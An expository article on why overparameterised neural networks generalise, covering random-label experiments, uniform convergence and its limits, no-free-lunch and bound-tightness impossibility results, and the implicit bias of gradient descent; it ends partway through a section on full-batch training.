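# Whether a single theory explains why overparameterised neural networks generalise

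## Why generalisation by overparameterised networks needs explaining

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them until the function fits a set of examples. An overparameterised network has more parameters than training examples, so it can usually fit all of the examples exactly, including any with wrong labels. According to classical statistics, it should then do badly on new data, but in practice such networks often do well. Researchers have offered several explanations, and it is still unclear whether one theory can explain the whole effect.

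### A model with two weights

A neural network is made of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. ReLU, a very common choice, replaces negative sums with zero. The output of the last layer is the prediction, and the training loss is the average penalty for wrong predictions on the training examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers this loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss on a random batch of examples rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. One pass over all the training examples is an epoch.

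Most of the remaining terms apply even to a model with no hidden layers, two weights and one training example. Suppose the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the example has input (1, 2) and correct answer 5, and the loss is ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)². Every pair of weights on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 gives zero loss, including (1, 2), (5, 0) and (0, 2.5). All three interpolate, meaning that they fit every training example exactly. But for the new input (1, 0) they predict 1, 5 and 0, and the training data doesn't determine which prediction is right. The first is right if the true rule is y = x₁ + 2x₂, and the second is right if it is y = 5x₁.

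SGD started from (0, 0) nevertheless ends at (1, 2), because every gradient is a multiple of the input (1, 2), so the weights can move only in that direction. This is an implicit bias, a training algorithm's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, describes how the loss curves around a solution. Here its rows are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and its eigenvalues are 5 and 0, so the loss rises steeply perpendicular to the line of solutions and stays constant along it. The largest eigenvalue is the usual measure of sharpness, and a flat minimum is a solution where this eigenvalue is small.

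Training error is the average error on the training examples, and test error is the average error on fresh examples from the same source. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. An interpolating network has zero training error, so its generalisation gap equals its test error. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) point out in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* that splitting test error into training error and the generalisation gap doesn't simplify the problem in this case.

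### The classical expectation

Statistical learning theory gives a reason to distrust a perfect fit. If a function is fixed in advance, its training error is an average over a random sample, so with enough examples it is likely to be close to the test error. But training uses the data to select a function, and the selected function may have a low training error by luck. The classical remedy is uniform convergence, a guarantee that, with high probability over the draw of the training set, training and test error are close for every function in a class at once. This guarantee covers whichever function in the class the algorithm selects.

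Whether a class has uniform convergence depends on its capacity, roughly its flexibility in fitting arbitrary data. For two-way classification, the standard measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3, because they can split some sets of three points in every possible way, but no set of four. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, restate the central theorem that a class has uniform convergence if and only if its capacity is finite, with a stronger guarantee when the capacity is smaller. They also warn against equating capacity with parameter count. For example, the curves sin(αx) have one parameter but infinite VC dimension.

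Rademacher complexity measures much the same thing on a particular set of inputs. To calculate it, one labels each input +1 or −1 by coin toss, finds the function in the class that best matches those labels, and averages the agreement over many rounds. The result is near 0 if the class cannot fit noise and near 1 if it can fit any labels, in which case a bound based on it is useless.

A neural network's capacity grows with its number of weights. Because that capacity is finite, the guarantee eventually applies, but only once the training examples far outnumber the most that the network could fit under any labelling. Textbooks therefore advise limiting capacity relative to the amount of data, so that the model doesn't fit noise, while leaving enough to capture real patterns. This can be done with a smaller model or with a regulariser such as weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero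 during training.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much noise standard networks can fit. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one, which left no relation between images and labels to learn. They ran SGD with the same settings as on the true labels. The networks were small versions of two convolutional image classifiers, Inception and AlexNet, and plain fully connected networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. The accuracies below, in per cent, are from runs with weight decay and data augmentation (training on randomly cropped copies of the images) switched off.

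| Network | Parameters | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
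| Fully connected, 1 layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Guessing gives 10 per cent accuracy. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer, and the networks fitted the training set just as well when Gaussian noise replaced the images. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. So a network can fit random labels and still learn much of the signal from the correct ones in the same training run. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a full-size Inception network reached 95.20 per cent training accuracy on random labels.

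In the true-label columns, all five networks fit the training set perfectly, but the one with the most parameters scores 52 per cent on the test set while Inception scores 86. An explanation of generalisation has to account for this difference as well as why every network beats guessing.

It is easy to prove that networks of this size can fit any labels. Zhang and colleagues construct a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights that fits arbitrary labels on n distinct inputs of dimension d. The first d weights project each input onto a line, so that every input becomes a different number. The next n are the thresholds of the hidden units, set so that the smallest number switches on one unit, the next smallest two, and so on. The last n are output weights, chosen in order from the smallest number to the largest, so that each corrects the output for one more input without changing the earlier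 ones. For CIFAR-10 images at the size used in the experiment, this network needs 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as Inception has. The surprise was that ordinary SGD finds such fits without special adjustments.

### What the experiment refutes

The capacity of the class of functions that Inception can express cannot explain its 14-point gap on true labels, because the capacity is the same in the random-label run, where the gap is 90 points. A bound that depends on capacity alone must hold in both runs, so it cannot guarantee a gap below 90 points, which on a ten-class task allows test accuracy as low as chance. Using the smaller class of functions that SGD can actually reach does not help, as Sterkenburg and colleagues note, because SGD reached the random-label fits too. Uniform stability has the same problem, because it measures how much the outcome of training can change in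 the worst case when one example changes, regardless of whether the labels mean anything. In *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) write that training performance may reveal "nothing at all" about test performance.

The capacity account fails even when explicit regularisation is considered. On ImageNet with true labels, switching off all explicit regularisers cut Inception's test accuracy from 77.84 to 59.80 per cent, a large loss, but the lower figure is still about 600 times the accuracy of random guessing. With dropout (randomly silencing units during training) and weight decay both on, the network still fitted 91.18 per cent of the random labels. AlexNet with weight decay, however, failed to converge on random labels for CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient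 for a small gap between training and test accuracy.

The experiment does not contradict the theorems. Finite capacity is necessary for a guarantee that covers every possible source of data, and photographs of cats and lorries are only one source. Nor does the experiment rule out explanations that depend on the data or on the specific function that training finds. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) grants that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail here, but argues that other bounds, decades old, do not, because they are tighter when the trained model is simple and do not penalise the class for being large. He also reproduces the noisy-label results with a Gaussian process, a classical statistical model that is not a neural network. His argument is a fair correction to the idea that all existing theory failed in 2016, but it leaves open why training on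 real labels should end at a simple function when so many complicated ones fit equally well.

### Four families of explanation

In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Johannsen (2026) sorts the main answers into four groups. Explanations based on optimisation dynamics hold that SGD has an implicit bias towards interpolating solutions that generalise. Those based on landscape geometry hold that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones and that training tends to end in them. Kernel approximations treat a very wide network as a linear model on nearly fixed features, which makes its generalisation much easier to analyse. Explanations based on structural sparsity hold that a large network contains a small subnetwork that can perform the task, so the parameter count overstates the network's effective size. All four must also account for double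 descent, the second fall in test error as models grow past the size at which they can interpolate. Johannsen writes that no single framework fully explains the effect and that these perspectives are "often studied in isolation".

The four explanations do not all agree even in the two-weight model. The loss has the same Hessian at every solution, so sharpness cannot favour any of them; Zhang and colleagues observe that this holds for linear models in general. SGD started from zero ends at (1, 2), whereas a preference for sparsity would pick (5, 0) or (0, 2.5), which each have only one nonzero weight. The kernel description is exact because the model is linear, and it agrees with SGD. The definitions alone do not determine whether the four agree in a deep network.

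### Which networks count as overparameterised

The standard example of an overparameterised network is an image classifier trained for many epochs on a fixed dataset. Most large language models are not overparameterised. They learn to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, so each token of training text counts as an example, and tokens usually far outnumber parameters. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual range as 20 to 2,000 tokens per parameter. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lists 1.6 trillion parameters and more than 32 trillion training tokens for its model V4-Pro, which puts it near the bottom of that range.

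Large language models cannot store all their training data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the usual language-model architecture, on random bit strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so any success must come from memorisation. They found a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 3.6 gigabytes. They cite a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes.

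When each token appears only once in training, the gap between training and test loss disappears. Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, explains that a fresh batch is independent of the current weights, so its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the test loss, and SGD in effect minimises test loss directly. On a second pass the weights already depend on the examples, so the argument no longer holds. Consistent with this, Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, found that training and test curves separate for an image classifier on CIFAR-10 but stay together for language models, even as he scaled model size by a factor of 500.

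The question of why interpolation does no harm therefore doesn't arise for these models, but we still need to explain why test loss falls as fast as it does, and why it falls faster for some architectures than for others. The two questions may be much the same. Nakkiran and colleagues trained image classifiers for equal numbers of steps, with either 100 passes over 50,000 synthetic CIFAR-like images or one pass over 5 million. Final test errors were close, often within 3 percentage points across 500 randomly chosen architectures, although the many-pass networks had large generalisation gaps. On this evidence, a network that learns quickly from fresh data also generalises well from repeated data. The comparison covers only image classification, and it stops once the many-pass network has nearly fitted its training set.

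Language models are also moving back towards overparameterisation. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) starts from the observation that compute is growing faster than the supply of good text, which pushes developers to repeat data. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) estimate that a token seen in a second epoch is worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. On a fixed corpus, though, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

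Kim and colleagues trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens. With the customary weight decay, the largest did worse than one with 600 million parameters. Loss fell steadily with size only after they raised weight decay to about 30 times its usual value. In the image experiments, by contrast, unregularised networks generalised fairly well. Part of the difference may be due to the metrics, because Zhang and colleagues counted wrong answers, while the loss in language modelling also penalises misplaced confidence. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, lists the theory of many-epoch training as urgent and leaves open whether language models have any regime in which interpolation is harmless.

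## What a single theory would have to do, and what is provably impossible

The question of why overparameterised networks generalise combines at least four questions: why training reaches zero error, why the solution it reaches predicts new data, why larger networks often do better than smaller ones, and how fast test error falls as the training set grows. An answer to one may not answer the others. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, SGD fitted random labels almost as readily as real ones, so whatever explains the fitting cannot by itself explain 86 per cent accuracy on real test images. Similarly, a theory of why one network generalises need not imply that a wider one does better.

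One kind of answer is a generalisation bound, a theorem that puts an upper limit on test error and holds with high probability over the draw of the training set. A bound can be correct but vacuous, meaning that it guarantees nothing better than guessing. For example, if a ten-class network has 14 per cent test error, an upper bound of 95 per cent is correct, but random guessing would give 90 per cent error.

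A quantitative prediction is a number that can turn out too high or too low. In *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan (2021) precisely estimates test error from unlabelled data without measuring the network's complexity. A simpler way to estimate test error is to use a validation set, a batch of labelled examples held back from training. But Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that it gives little insight into why an algorithm generalises.

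A causal mechanism is a claim about what produces the low test error. If the claim is right, removing the supposed cause while leaving the rest of training unchanged should raise test error. A single theory of generalisation would need a mechanism and predictions precise enough to test it. It would probably not need a bound, although much of the theoretical work since 2016 has focused on bounds.

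### Tests for an explanation

The random-label experiment shows that an explanation must at least distinguish real labels from random ones. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, set stricter criteria for bounds. A bound should be small, preferably below 1, and vary with width and depth as the measured generalisation gap does. It should grow as more training labels are flipped, and shrink with more training data at the same rate as test error. It should also apply to the network that SGD produced, not only to a compressed or otherwise altered copy. In 2019, every known bound met some of these criteria, but none met them all.

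A bound on test error should shrink as the training set grows. Even a crude bound based on network size does this, falling as 1/√n for n training examples. Newer bounds replaced network size with norms of the trained weights, and Nagarajan and Kolter tested how these bounds change with n. They trained five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using batches of one example. They stopped when the score for the correct class beat every other score by at least 10 on 99 per cent of the training images. Test error fell as 1/n^0.43, but two leading bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data cuts test error by a factor of 2.7 but raises the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8.

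The bounds grow with the number of training examples, n, because the weights also grow. The weights' distance from their starting values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most by which each weight matrix can stretch its input) grew roughly in proportion to n. Both quantities are in the numerator of the bounds, and together they grow faster than the √n in the denominator. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the exponent is not fixed. Still, a theory that attributes generalisation to weights staying small has to explain why the weights grow while the network improves.

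### A classifier that generalises without uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter trace the trouble to uniform convergence itself. Their main example is simple enough to work out by hand.

Each label y is +1 or −1. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which form the vector 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. It also has D noise coordinates, which are independent Gaussians with variance 32/D, so the squared length of the noise part is about 32. D is much larger than n. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and is trained with one gradient step, which adds y times the input to the weights for each of the n examples. After this step, the signal weights are 2nu, and the noise weights are the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

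The classifier is right when its output times y is positive. The signal always contributes 2nu · 2u = 4 to this product. The contribution of the noise depends on the input:

| Input | Signal | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about +32 | about 36 |
| Fresh example | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise flipped | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The noise weights include each training example's own noise vector, whose product with itself is about 32. A fresh example's noise is independent of the weights, so its contribution has mean zero and standard deviation 32√(n/D). If D is 1,024 times n, the standard deviation is 1, and the classifier misclassifies only about 3 in 100,000 fresh examples.

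If we flip the sign of every noise vector in a training set S and leave the signals and labels alone, we get a new set S′. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S′ is exactly as probable as S. Yet the classifier trained on S gets every example in S′ wrong.

Uniform convergence cannot give a useful guarantee here. It lets us set aside a small fraction δ of unlucky datasets, but on every remaining dataset, every classifier in the class must have an error close to its test error. Nagarajan and Kolter make the class as small as possible, keeping only the classifiers that the algorithm would learn from the remaining datasets. If δ is at most a quarter, at most a quarter of datasets are set aside and at most another quarter lose their flipped partner, so at least half remain together with their partners. Nearly all of these give a good classifier. For any such dataset S, the classifier has a test error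 below some tiny ε but an error of 1 on S′, so the guarantee can be no better than 1 − ε. Restricting the class to good classifiers doesn't help, because each one fails on its own flipped dataset and setting aside a small fraction of datasets cannot remove all of those.

Neural networks can behave in the same way. Nagarajan and Kolter drew points in 1,000 dimensions from two spheres with a common centre and radii 1 and 1.1, one sphere per class. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, and test error fell roughly as 1/√n as the number of training points n grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. They then moved every training point straight onto the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The new set has the same distribution as an ordinary training set, but the network misclassified every point in it. Near a training point, the decision boundary bulges so far that the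 network gives the nearby part of both spheres the same label, while near a fresh point the boundary usually runs between the spheres. The evidence for this failure is experimental, because nobody can write down what SGD learns in this case.

### What fails and what escapes

Later papers sometimes overstate the result. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) says Nagarajan and Kolter proved that, for deep networks, every uniform bound is uninformative if its class of functions is chosen before the data are seen. Their theorem covers only constructed examples. For deep networks in general, they conjecture that SGD finds a fit that is simple on a large scale but fluctuates microscopically around the training points.

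Even in the linear example, the impossibility result does not rule out several approaches. The classifier has high error on the flipped dataset but low test error, which is the opposite of overfitting. The argument therefore does not apply to a guarantee that rules out only overfitting, though the standard tools are hard to make one-sided in this way. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which look one-sided, are also nearly vacuous here. The result also does not cover explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, or altered networks. Setting the noise weights to zero gives a classifier with few parameters and an excellent bound, but that bound does not apply to the original classifier.

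The most interesting escape is stability, the property that removing one training example changes the outcome of training very little. If we remove an example from the linear classifier's training set, retrain, and test on that example, its score drops from about 36 to about 4, but it is still classified correctly. The leave-one-out error, which is the average error when this is repeated for every example, is therefore close to zero, as it should be. Stability won't cover every case either. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (Katende, 2026) argues that some linear regressions interpolate and predict well even though replacing one example shifts some predictions appreciably.

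Generalisation can be explained even where uniform convergence fails. As the table above shows, the classifier generalises because the signal adds up across examples while the noise does not. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) extends this kind of reasoning to trained networks, with memorised noise confined to directions that do not show up on test data.

### No free lunch

Another obstacle applies to learning itself, whatever the method of proof. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version of the no-free-lunch theorem that needs only counting. Suppose a function assigns one of k values to each of N inputs, and the training data reveal its value at n of them. Then k^(N−n) functions agree with the data, and at any unseen input they divide evenly among the k values. Every prediction rule therefore does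 exactly as well as chance on unseen inputs when averaged over all functions.

In an example from Ebtekar and colleagues, inputs and values both run from 0 to 18, and the data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The obvious guess, f(x) = x, gives f(0) = 0, while x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with arithmetic modulo 19, fits the data equally well and gives f(0) = 9. The size of their classes is no reason to prefer either function, because the first is one of 361 straight lines and the second is one of 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. We can use learning theory to certify that a small class won't overfit, but not to find out which small class contains a good approximation to the truth. So, as Ebtekar and colleagues put it, we can provably prevent overfitting or underfitting but not both.

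Experience with earlier problems doesn't remove this limit. If each past problem reveals one whole function, predicting the next function is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) reaches the compatible conclusion that a learning method can be justified relative to a model, but no model has an absolute justification.

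The random-label experiment illustrates the no-free-lunch theorem. When labels are drawn uniformly from all possible labellings, no method can expect to do better than guessing. The true labels of photographs are nothing like such a draw, so the theorem is little evidence against a theory of learning from photographs, but any such theory must include an assumption about them. Ebtekar and colleagues would assume that the data have a short description given the information already available. Their ideal learner weights all computer programs accordingly. No computer can run it, so it is a standard of comparison rather than a mechanism inside a network.

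### When nobody can tell whether learning succeeded

Gastpar and colleagues show that even estimating test error from what happened in training, a weaker goal than guaranteeing low test error on all data, has limits. They call a bound uniformly tight if, with high probability over the training set, it is close to the true test error for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. After more than a dozen published bounds had failed this standard empirically, they asked whether any bound could meet it.

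Their first result concerns bounds that depend only on the training set, the learned function and the class it comes from. It assumes that the class can label some set of d inputs in every possible way, that any of those labellings may be the true one, and that the training set has at most d/2 examples drawn uniformly from these inputs. Every such bound is then off by about 1/8 or more in a large share of cases.

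The case n = d/2 shows why. Suppose the learned function h fits the data. The true rule could be h itself, in which case the error is zero. It could also be a random labelling that agrees with h on the training set. Then h is wrong on about half of the unseen inputs, which is at least a quarter of all inputs. The data and h are the same in both cases, so the bound has the same value and is off by at least 1/8 in one of them.

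There is an obvious reply. The case where h is exactly right involves an algorithm with a built-in preference for h, and a bound that took the algorithm into account could exploit that. The second result of Gastpar and colleagues therefore allows the bound to depend on a complete description of the algorithm. It has three premises:

- The collection of possible tasks is too broad for any algorithm to learn from n examples. (This is their definition of an overparameterised setting, and it refers to tasks rather than to a count of weights.)
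- The collection has two parts whose training sets overlap in distribution, so a training set often fails to reveal which part it came from.
- The algorithm learns the tasks in one part well.

Under these premises, no estimate of test error can be accurate across the whole collection. The best possible estimate gets worse as the algorithm does better on the part of the collection it is suited to.

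One concrete case uses functions that multiply each input coordinate by a fixed coefficient and add the results modulo 11. Any two such functions disagree on 10/11 of all inputs, so a learned function is either perfect or wrong on about 91 per cent of them. With fewer examples than coordinates, an algorithm biased towards some of these functions will output one of them whenever one fits the data. That function may be the true one or may fit by coincidence, and the data often look the same in both cases. Any estimate of the algorithm's error is therefore off by at least 0.45 with probability above 0.4. For comparison, choosing between "perfect" and "91 per cent wrong" by coin toss fails with probability 0.5.

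Some architectures can provably learn functions of this type with SGD when the arithmetic is modulo 2, but nobody trains image classifiers on such tasks. The theorem requires rival tasks that produce the same data and very different test errors. Whether such tasks occur in natural data is an empirical question, and Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that the relevance of their results to existing bounds is open to debate. They suggest either specifying the data distributions for which a bound is meant to be tight or making assumptions about the algorithm that exclude the problematic kind of preference.

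### Theorems that take the ways out

Work from 2025 and 2026 has sharpened the impossibility results and found exceptions. In *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider a class of VC dimension d and a training set no larger than √d/10. They prove that for some set of target functions, an algorithm's error on new data cannot be estimated reliably. For any algorithm that picks from this set whenever a member fits the data, every estimate is off by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/6. They also prove that an algorithm has a tight bound if its loss changes little when several training examples are removed. The linear classifier above suggests why this matters, since stability gave the right answer in that case and uniform convergence gave none.

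*A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) shows that perfect training accuracy does not in itself prevent us from estimating test error. The paper's learner trains a base classifier and then memorises the training examples that it got wrong, so its training error is always zero. The estimate of its test error is the fraction of training examples that the base classifier got wrong and that occur only once in the sample. If all 1,000 examples are distinct and the base classifier missed 50, the estimate is 5 per cent. This works for every data distribution and every labelling, provided that the base classifier comes from a class whose VC dimension is small compared with n. However, the theorem does not guarantee that the error will be low, and an ordinary network has no visible division between a base classifier and its memorised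 exceptions.

Other results make an assumption about the data. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) considers a ReLU network of width W and depth D, with weights drawn at random from all bounded settings that fit n training examples. If a much smaller network, of width w and depth d, closely approximates the true rule, the large network errs on a share of new inputs of order wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 5 and d = 3, the large network has about 9 million weights but wdWD is only 150,000, so the network could generalise from far fewer examples than it has weights.

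However, the neglected constant grows with the input dimension, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, so the theorem gives no useful figure for image classifiers. Label noise weakens the theorem further. If a fraction ε of the labels is corrupt, the error bound is of order Wε. For W = 1,000, this bound is informative only when fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong, and Zhang and colleagues' networks tolerated far more noise than that.

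An assumption about data can also be too weak to be of much use. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, prove a limit on the generalisation gap that holds for models of any size. It requires only that the order of the training examples doesn't matter and that there are enough of them relative to the exponential of the data's Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly the distribution spreads its probability. Random labels spread the distribution more evenly, so the limit correctly rises. But for a source with M equally likely examples, the exponential of the entropy is M, so the guarantee needs a number of training examples comparable to the number that exist. The theorem therefore cannot explain how image classifiers succeed on photographs unlike any single training image.

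### None yet, none possible, or several at once

No single theory has succeeded yet, and Johannsen's 2026 survey still found no framework that explains the whole effect. The theorems here rule out a guarantee of learning, or a uniformly tight bound, for all data distributions, but few people who ask why image classifiers work need either. None of the theorems comes close to proving that no single theory can succeed, which would require covering theories that make assumptions about the data and algorithm.

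To avoid the theorems above, a theory must make an assumption that isn't circular. Assuming that networks generalise on data suited to networks is consistent with every theorem but explains nothing. Madhow and Wang's assumption that a small network approximates the true rule is better, because it can be false and has consequences of its own.

The remaining claim is that several true theories answer different questions, or the same question at different levels. For the linear classifier, the mechanism is that gradient descent accumulates signal faster than noise, while the classifier's stability when one example is removed gives an accurate estimate of its error. Both accounts are true, and neither replaces the other. Two accounts are rivals when they predict different results for the same experiment. For instance, if generalisation comes from SGD's bias towards certain solutions, replacing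 SGD with a random draw from the weights that fit the data should eliminate it, whereas it should largely remain if Madhow and Wang's theorem describes real networks.

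## Optimisation dynamics: whether the training algorithm selects the solution

In explanations based on optimisation dynamics, the training algorithm has an implicit bias towards those exact fits to the training data that also predict new data well. Mathematicians have proved exactly which solution gradient descent reaches for linear models and a few slightly richer ones. They have no such proof for practical networks, so researchers test the idea by replacing SGD with another method that also fits the training data perfectly and measuring how much test accuracy changes.

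### The smallest-norm solution

In linear regression with more weights than training examples, gradient descent from zero ends at the exact fit with the smallest norm (the shortest weight vector). With squared-error loss, the gradient on one example is the prediction error multiplied by that example's input. Each step therefore adds multiples of training inputs to the weights, so weights that start at zero remain a combination of training inputs. If training ends at the exact fit w, any other exact fit equals w + v, where v gives an output of zero on every training input. So v is perpendicular to all the training inputs, and hence to w, which is a combination of them. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of w + v is |w|² + |v|², which is more than |w|².

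In the two-weight model with input (1, 2) and target 5, the first step, with step size 0.1, moves the weights from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), where the prediction is 2.5. Each further step halves the remaining error, so the weights pass through (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75) on their way to (1, 2). Every exact fit has the form (1 + 2t, 2 − t) for some number t, and its squared length, 5 + 5t², is smallest at t = 0, which is the point (1, 2). The alternatives (5, 0) and (0, 2.5) correspond to t = 2 and t = −0.5.

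The result depends on the starting point as well as the algorithm. Gradient descent cannot change the part of the weights that is perpendicular to the training inputs, so from (2, −1) it ends at (3, 1), the exact fit closest to where it began. The randomness of SGD makes no difference here, because the same argument applies whether a step uses one example or all of them, provided that training converges to an exact fit.

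A short weight vector does not guarantee good predictions. For example, the weight vector (1, 2) is wrong if the true rule is y = 5x₁. An implicit bias explains which fit training reaches, but it explains generalisation only if the true rule is the kind the bias favours.

### The maximum-margin classifier

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the model's output multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1. Suppose the data are linearly separable, meaning some linear classifier gets every training label right. Doubling that classifier's weights doubles every m and lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimise it. During training the weights grow without limit, and only their direction can converge. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that it converges to the maximum-margin direction, the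 one whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

This happens because the loss falls exponentially as m grows. If two training examples have m equal to 1 and 2 when the weight vector has length 1, they have m equal to 10 and 20 when its length reaches 10. The first example then counts about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as much in the gradient. From then on, the examples nearest the boundary determine almost every change in the weight vector's direction.

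According to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), this holds for any starting point if the step size is small enough, but convergence is very slow. The distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks as 1/log t after t steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why further training can be useful long after training error has reached zero, even while validation loss is rising.

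The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that when inputs have more dimensions than there are examples, infinitely many directions classify the training set perfectly, and standard generalisation bounds from older theory favour those with a large margin. Lyu and Li extended the result in 2020 to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property. The guarantee is weaker than in the linear case, because training may end at a direction that only meets the first-order conditions for a maximum. Still, *Position* (2026), a paper on research methods, cites Lyu and Li's finding that margins kept growing after interpolation in small networks on MNIST and CIFAR.

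### Low rank in deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinear function between them. It can compute only what a single matrix W could, but the extra layers change which W gradient descent finds.

The usual test is matrix sensing, in which the learner recovers an unknown matrix from a few measurements. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the matrix's entries, with known weights. A 5 × 5 matrix has 25 unknown entries, so 15 measurements leave infinitely many candidates. But if the matrix has rank one, meaning it is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, it has only nine degrees of freedom, and 15 measurements can be enough to determine it.

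A single-layer model trained from zero finds the matrix with the smallest sum of squared entries that fits the training data. That matrix is a combination of the training measurements, so it gives zero for any new measurement perpendicular to them, whatever the true answer. A two-layer network does much better. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) restates a theorem that gradient descent on such a network recovers the unknown low-rank matrix almost exactly, with probability approaching 1 as width grows. The theorem assumes very small Gaussian starting weights, small steps and measurements with a restricted isometry property. Such measurements roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, so two clearly different low-rank matrices cannot give nearly the same measurements.

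The low-rank bias arises because the gradient for each layer contains the other layer's weights as a factor. A component of W therefore grows at a rate proportional to its current size. If one component grows at twice the rate of another, it grows 1,000-fold while the other grows about 32-fold. When both start near zero, the faster one can fit the data while the slower one is still negligible. Small starting weights produce sparse solutions in some other models for a similar reason.

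The implicit bias depends on the architecture and the loss as well as on gradient descent. Adding a layer replaces a preference for small entries with a preference for low rank. With an exponential loss, fully connected deep linear networks trained on separable data still end at the maximum-margin direction. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, point out that most analyses of this kind stop at linear or two-layer models because it is difficult to work out where training ends in more complicated ones.

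### Training without gradient noise

One popular version of the optimisation account credits the noise that random batches add to SGD's steps. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, removed this noise by computing every gradient on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They used ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, and at first simply kept the settings that work for SGD. Accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, and they then recovered it in stages:

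| Training method | Steps | Validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70 |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42 |
| Full batch, longer training | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| Full batch, longer training, gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| Full batch, longer training, clipping, gradient penalty, higher learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68 |

An approximate analysis shows that SGD with step size τ behaves roughly like gradient descent on the ordinary loss plus a penalty, which is τ/4 times the average squared length of the batch gradients. SGD therefore tends towards solutions where the gradient is small on every batch as well as on the whole training set. Geiping and colleagues added this penalty to the loss explicitly, using fixed batches. They also used gradient clipping, which limits the length of each step.

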